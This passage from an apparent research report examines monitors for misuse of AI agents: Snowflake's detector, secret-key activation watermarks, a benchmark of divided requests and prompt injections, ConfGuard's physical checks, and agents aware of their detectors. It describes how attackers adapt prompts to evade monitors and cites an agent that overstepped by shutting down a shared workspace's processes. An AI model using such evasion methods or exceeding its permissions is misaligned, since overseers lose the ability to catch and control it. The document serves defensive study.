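| Confirmed | 21 | 3.4% |
| Possible detection | 2 | 0.3% |

If each review took half an hour, the staff would have spent about 14 hours per confirmed case. Most of the false alarms came from work whose individual steps resemble those of an attack, such as security reviews, permission checks and repairs to broken systems. Some confirmed cases involved misuse by people, and others involved agents that went beyond what they had been asked to do. In some of the confirmed cases, other controls had already blocked the attempt.

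This account comes from Snowflake, which plans to sell the product, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked it. Snowflake says the figures don't measure accuracy in production, because the detector selected the sessions and the reviewers used a conservative standard. A review of flagged sessions also can't show how many harmful sessions the detector missed.

Another Snowflake post describes a two-stage version that handles about 18,000 agent sessions a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or at most 36. If only 3.4% of the flagged sessions were real cases, as in the earlier review, staff would find about one a day. In one trial, this version examined about 12,000 sessions from engineers and flagged three people. One was a real case, in which an agent had shut down a process for every user of a shared workspace. The other two were false alarms caused by software development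 that resembled network mapping.

Moving the threshold would not have separated these cases, because the harmless sessions contained the same kinds of action as the harmful ones. Snowflake found that telling the monitor each person's role and permissions helped. In a trial on about 6,000 sessions from staff who test the company's defences, the first stage found risky activity by every participant, but the system raised no alerts once it considered their authorisation. The company then depends on those permissions being accurate and up to date, because an authorised tester who misuses their access will look much like one doing their job.

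## Which defences hold when those being monitored know the AI monitor?

Most of the tests in the last section used attacks that weren't designed to score below a particular monitor's threshold. Several widely used AI monitors are free to download, so an attacker can use a private copy to tailor attacks to that monitor.

A defender can respond by making the monitor depend on a secret key, by scoring long sequences of actions instead of single messages, or by restricting what the AI system may do.

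### A monitor with a secret key

As a language model writes, it represents each piece of text internally as a long list of numbers, called activations. Such a list works like an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, train a model so that the arrow's direction gives away harmful answers, but only to someone who holds a key. The method has four steps:

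1. Use the secret key to draw a random direction, w.
2. Collect harmful and harmless answers, and mark where the harm begins in each harmful one.
3. Train the model further, so that its activations h turn towards w in harmful text and away from w in harmless text.
4. In use, average the alignment of h with w over each answer, and raise an alarm if the average passes a threshold.

The alignment is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows:

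c = (h · w) ÷ (|h| |w|)

It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For each piece of text in a training answer, the training minimises

- D − λsc if the answer is harmful
- D + λsc if the answer is harmless

D measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the original model, λ sets the watermark's strength, and s rises from 0 to 1 towards the end of the answer, where harm tends to be more explicit. Penalising D stops training from degrading the model. On seven standard tests, the trained model scored between 2.2 points lower and 0.1 points higher than the original.

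The key gives far more protection than a secret threshold does, because an attacker may need only ten probes to find a threshold. In a space of 3,600 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is usually within 0.03 of zero, and even the best of a million random guesses at w would have a cosine of only about 0.08 with it. The defender could even publish the threshold, because an attacker who doesn't know w can't calculate the score to compare with it.

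### How much the key helped

The attacker in these tests knows the original model, the training method and how the defender draws keys, and can send the deployed model any number of prompts. They don't know the key and never learn whether a prompt set off an alarm. They can train a copy with a different key and look for prompts that produce harmful answers without setting off the copy's alarm. If a public monitor has no key, the copy can be exact, so any prompt that evades the copy also evades the deployed monitor.

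Aremu and colleagues compared their monitor with two downloadable safety classifiers and with a probe, a detector that reads the model's activations but uses no key. They set each monitor's threshold to give a 1% false positive rate. The table shows the share of harmful answers each monitor caught when the same automated search method produced the prompts.

| Monitor | Secret key | Prompts not adapted to a monitor | Prompts adapted to a stand-in for the monitor |
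|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | No | 10% | 15% |
| Qwen3Guard | No | 12% | 21% |
| Probe | No | 25% | 7% |
| Activation watermark | Yes | 32% | 63% |

The watermark caught three times as many of the adapted attacks as the next best monitor. The fairest comparison is with the probe, because the researchers trained it on the same data as the watermark. Attackers who adapted to their own probe cut the catch rate of the researchers' probe from 25% to 7%, because probes trained this way learn much the same direction.

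The researchers say the watermark's catch rate rose from 32% to 63% on the adapted prompts because evading one random key does not carry over to another, but that should have left the rate unchanged. Both safety classifiers also caught slightly more of the adapted prompts, so the two sets of prompts probably differ in other ways. An attacker who found that adapting backfired would stop doing it, so a defender should plan for the watermark to catch about 32% of attacks like these.

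Some keys worked better than others. Prompts that evaded one key evaded another 24% to 59% of the time, and 37% on average. When the researchers looked for prompts that evaded four keys at once, they found only 16 among 1,000 candidates. Six of those also evaded a fifth key, which is close to the 37% average, though 16 prompts are too few to measure the rate well. The researchers suspect that the remaining evasions come from answers that give a weak signal under any key. If so, changing the key won't prevent them.

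Other models supplied the labels in these experiments. One classified answers as harmful or harmless, and another marked where the harm began in the training data. If these models miss some kind of harm, the watermark may never be trained to signal it, and the test may not reveal the gap.

### How the key could leak

Aremu and colleagues claim their results only for attackers who get no verdicts from the real monitor. But a company that suspends accounts after alarms reveals the monitor's verdicts to attackers, even if it delays the suspensions.

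The key could also leak through the trained model. In the tests, the attacker has the original model but can only send prompts to the trained one. Anyone who obtained the trained model could study its activations and might recover the direction, so the method doesn't suit a company that publishes its models. The key could also leak through staff who can read it, or through logs that store activations together with scores. To replace a leaked key, the company has to retrain the model and set a new threshold. Training took about four hours on one graphics card for a model with seven billion parameters, and would take much longer for the largest models.

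Even if the key is safe, an attacker can keep trying, because the monitor works silently and doesn't block the harmful answer when it raises an alarm. At a 63% catch rate, someone who makes one attempt from each of three accounts has a 75% chance that at least one attempt raises no alarm. The monitor is therefore most useful for finding and closing accounts that are hard to replace.

Secrecy also has a drawback for honest users. Aremu and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden monitor could enforce rules that users might contest. But only the key has to stay secret, so a company can still tell its users that it monitors them and what it looks for.

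### Harm divided into harmless requests

A key protects the score of each answer, but some harm is spread over many answers that are harmless on their own. In one example, a user gives an agent a series of small office tasks: write an email about a security update, open an email account, send the email to a company's staff, and save the replies. Together, these tasks let the user steal the staff's passwords. A monitor that scores each message separately has little evidence of the theft, much as a stateless detector has little evidence of an attack when each residual is small.

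The example comes from *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026), which contains about 6,200 agent transcripts. They include divided requests like these, prompt injections, harmless tasks, and cases in which the agent refuses.

They also measured whether the first alarm came at a useful time. They defined a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes with the action that achieves the goal. In the password example, which has 72 messages numbered from 0, the window runs from message 25, where the agent starts trying to send the email, to message 68, where it sends out the stolen data. An alarm at message 1 would have no basis, and one at message 71 would be too late.

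The table shows results for three of the monitors, all running on the same language model. For each measure, the researchers chose the best threshold with a false positive rate of at most 10%.

| What the monitor reads and rates | Divided requests caught | First alarm in the window | Injections caught | First alarm in the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message, for the agent's action | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
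| The whole conversation, for its overall intent | 96% | 17% | No usable threshold | No usable threshold |
| The whole conversation, for the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |

When the monitor read the whole conversation, it missed about 5% of divided attacks, down from 22%. Its performance also depended on what it rated. The harmless injection transcripts also contain a planted instruction, but the agent ignores it. The monitor that rated overall intent gave 63% of those transcripts the highest possible score, so no threshold could bring its false positive rate down to 10%.

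The timing figures overstate the monitors' performance because the researchers chose those thresholds with hindsight. When they set the threshold beforehand on separate harmless transcripts, the monitor in the last row raised its first alarm inside the window in only 21% of divided attacks, and too early in 74%. Early alarms may still be useful, since in a sample of 21 from three monitors, 18 came while the agent was preparing for the harm, for instance by drafting the deceptive email.

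A false positive rate of 10% is also far too high for most services. Snowflake's monitor handles 18,000 sessions a day, so that rate would mean 1,800 false alarms daily. The main monitors' scores cluster at a few values, so the researchers could seldom get the false positive rate down to 2%.

Reading sequences also costs more. A monitor that rereads the whole conversation so far to score each message processes 2,628 messages in a 72-message session, about 37 times as many as one that reads each message once. The company can save money by scoring only the agent's messages.

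### Five tries against the monitor

Pramod and colleagues also ran a small test with an adversary that learned from the alarms. For each kind of attack, they took the first 40 harmful transcripts that a monitor had caught. A language model then reworded parts of the text, but could not change the harmful actions. It had up to five tries per transcript, and after each failure it received the position of the alarm and the monitor's reasons.

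| Monitor | Threshold, on a scale of 1 to 10 | Injections that evaded it | Divided requests that evaded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates overall intent | 5 | 5 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Rates the latest action | 5 | 2 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Rates the latest action | Set for 10% false positives | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 |

Every success came on the first or second try, so further feedback did not help. Rewording helped little because the best monitor rates the agent's actions, which the adversary could not change.

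However, the samples are small, and zero evasions in 40 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. For injections, the threshold in the last row was 1.2, so the adversary could succeed only if almost every score was the lowest possible. The same model wrote and reworded the transcripts, and another model might have found wordings that it did not find.

The researchers warn that the test does not estimate how often a live attacker would succeed. The test uses fixed transcripts, but a live attacker who learns that an action raises an alarm can try other actions to reach the same goal.

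### Linking accounts, and what it costs

A monitor that reads a whole session normally starts over at the next one, so an attacker can split the harm across sessions or accounts, as in the split attacks on separate CUSUMs. Pramod and colleagues did not test this, but they name harm spread across sessions and users as the next thing to study.

If one agent hands out pieces of a harmful task to several others, the company should monitor the coordinating agent, because its transcript contains every piece while each of the other transcripts looks harmless. When a person divides a task among several accounts, no single transcript contains every piece, so the company has to reconstruct one by linking the accounts through a shared payment card, device or phone number.

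Linking accounts runs into the base-rate problem again, because a million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. A test that wrongly links one pair in a billion would still create about 500 false links, each mixing the activity of two strangers.

Linking accounts correctly can do harm too. Suppose 50 people in an office use accounts paid for with one company card, and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm each month. The chance that at least one of them gets a false alarm in a month is about 40%. If the company suspends linked accounts together, one false alarm locks out all 50 people. It would be fairer to use links only to decide which sessions to review together, and to require evidence against each account before suspending it.

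Linking also requires the company to keep more information about everyone for longer. Strict identity checks make accounts harder to replace, which strengthens almost every defence in this report, but they exclude people who have good reasons to stay anonymous. If the company keeps only scores and deletes the text, a reviewer can't see whether several harmless requests add up to a harmful one. If it deletes the links after a month, an attacker can avoid being linked to earlier activity by waiting that long.

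Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as a surveillance mechanism over users, and their results show how it can burden people who cause no harm. They tested transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. The monitors that rated actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts on most models. The monitor that rated overall intent flagged 82% to 99% on nine models, often because the refusal mentioned the harm.

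### Checking actions against a physical reference

A defender can check whether facts that the attacker can't change justify the agent's action, instead of looking for signs of an attack. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) applies this to agents that schedule maintenance. Its agent uses a model to predict from sensor readings how many operating cycles an engine has left, looks up the procedure in a manual, and orders work. An attacker might plant instructions in the manual or slightly alter the sensor readings.

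ConfGuard checks the agent's decision against a fixed rule. It puts a margin of 27.9 cycles around the engine's predicted remaining life. The engine needs maintenance now if the whole range is below 25 cycles, no action if the whole range is above 60, and an inspection otherwise.

Suppose the prediction is 70 cycles and a planted bulletin tells the agent to replace the part immediately. The range is 42.1 to 97.9 cycles, so the rule requires an inspection. ConfGuard rejects the order for immediate maintenance, gives the agent one chance to correct it, and refers it to a person if the agent doesn't. An attacker who knows the rule can work out which decision will pass, but that is the decision the engine's condition already supports.

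(As printed, the rule could hardly ever order immediate maintenance, because the top of the range falls below 25 only if the predicted life is negative. The results probably come from a looser version that acts when the bottom of the range falls below 25.)

With Qwen3-14B as the agent and a cautious prompt as the only defence, planted instructions changed the decision in 29% of cases. With ConfGuard, they changed it in none of 300 cases. Arunkumar and colleagues point out that this result follows from the design. They count an attack as successful only if it produces a decision that the rule rejects, so the test could only have revealed a mistake in the software.

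### When the attacker controls the sensors

The decision rule does not protect against false sensor readings. When it was used alone, sensor attacks caused harmful decisions in 88% of cases, compared with 54% under the cautious prompt, because the rule forced the agent to act on false readings even when the agent would otherwise have chosen a harmless inspection.

ConfGuard therefore has a second check, which the researchers call a physics clock. An engine's remaining life can't rise, and it falls by at most one cycle per cycle of use. The check carries the last 30 accepted predictions forward to the present, takes their median, and alerts a person if the new prediction is too far from it. With both checks in place, sensor attacks caused harmful decisions in 12% of cases.

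The clock gives a limit on the attack impact. An attacker who raises no alarm can shift a prediction by at most

slack + tolerance

The slack is the distance between the honest prediction and the nearest value the engine's history allows, and the tolerance is the threshold. The researchers compared the clock with other defences on simulated jet engines. For each defence, the table shows the share of readings from healthy engines that an attacker could turn into a needless order for immediate maintenance.

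| Defence | Harmless readings sent to a person | Attack designed without the defence in mind | Attacker who knows the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 70.2% | Not applicable |
| Training the predictor on attacks | Not applicable | 3.7% | 48.5% |
| Flagging uncertain predictions | 5.0% | 23.5% | 92.5% |
| Flagging statistically unusual readings | 1.9% | 0% | 50.4% |
| Physics clock | 2.7% | 0.6% | 4.6% |

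Flagging unusual readings fails on half the readings once the attacker knows the threshold, although it looks like the best defence before then. The attacker can keep the anomaly score low and still move the prediction of the engine's remaining life a long way, because the score has no fixed relation to remaining life. The clock scores the prediction itself, so keeping that score low limits how far the attacker can move the prediction.

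The 4.6% applies to an attacker who alters one reading, which is checked against an unaltered history. Each false prediction that passes joins the history, so a persistent attacker can shift the baseline and then trigger a needless order on 63.8% of healthy readings. The clock still slows this attacker, who needs at least four readings to bring a healthy engine to that point. Updating the history only at an inspection every 25 cycles reduced the figure to 48.0%. With inspections every 50 cycles, it rose to 65.5% because the outdated history no longer followed the engine closely.

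An attacker can also try to trigger alarms instead of avoiding them. Sensor readings altered to do this sent 96.1% of decisions to a person, which makes the agent useless and overwhelms the staff. The researchers have no defence against this attack, but they say it is easy to notice.

### Where this kind of limit applies

ConfGuard protects only the urgency of the work. Planted instructions that corrupted the part number, the technician or the date succeeded in 16% of cases, compared with 18% without ConfGuard. Adding a check on where each value came from stopped all of these attacks in the test. Arunkumar and colleagues chose to protect urgency because they put the cost of a missed engine failure at $50,000 and that of most other mistakes at $100 to $2,000.

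Most of the evidence comes from simulated engines, and the tests with a language model used only the simplest simulated dataset. On data from a real compressor, an attacker could trigger a needless order on 99.8% of healthy readings without the clock and 10.4% with it. But an attacker could still hide 18.3% of impending failures, because the clock's tolerance of 2.5 days was longer than the two-day limit it was protecting.

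The method also needs a quantity with known physical behaviour, and few tasks given to AI agents have one. Some tasks have a trusted record that can be used instead. For example, a shop can use its payment records to stop its agent from refunding more than the customer paid, regardless of what the customer writes or how the monitor scores it. But there is no comparable record of whether an answer to a chemistry question will help someone do harm.

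### AI agents that know the detector

The evidence so far concerns attackers outside the agent, who have to get it to act for them. An agent trying to avoid alarms could choose its own actions. Pramod and colleagues contrast their low evasion rates with those in SLEIGHT-Bench, a set of 40 attacks by agents. A monitor running on Claude Opus 4.6 with a 1% false positive rate missed 20 of them in all ten trials. SLEIGHT-Bench's designers wrote the attacks to evade monitors, so this figure doesn't show how often an agent would evade one unprompted.

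In *Lie Rarely, Lie Big*, Anand and Pappas (2026) study a team of robots run by language models, where one robot is compromised and knows the detectors' thresholds. They derive a limit on the errors this robot can cause for a given number of extra alarms. The robot doesn't know which of its reports the other robots will check, which limits it much as a hidden threshold would.

### Randomised thresholds on AI monitors

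The activation watermark draws its direction at random but keeps its threshold fixed, and the tests of the misuse monitors and ConfGuard also used fixed thresholds. These experiments therefore don't show whether a randomised threshold would help an AI monitor as much as it helped the intrusion detectors of Lisý and colleagues. A language model can score the same transcript differently each time, which acts a little like a randomised threshold. But nobody chose the size of this variation to deter attackers, and Pramod and colleagues averaged five scores to reduce it.

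The gain from randomising would depend, as in the threshold games, on how much an attacker gives up to lower their score, so a proper test would have to measure that. Randomising looks more promising against bulk misuse, such as copying a whole catalogue, than against reworded requests, because a bulk copier can lower the score only by taking less or working more slowly.
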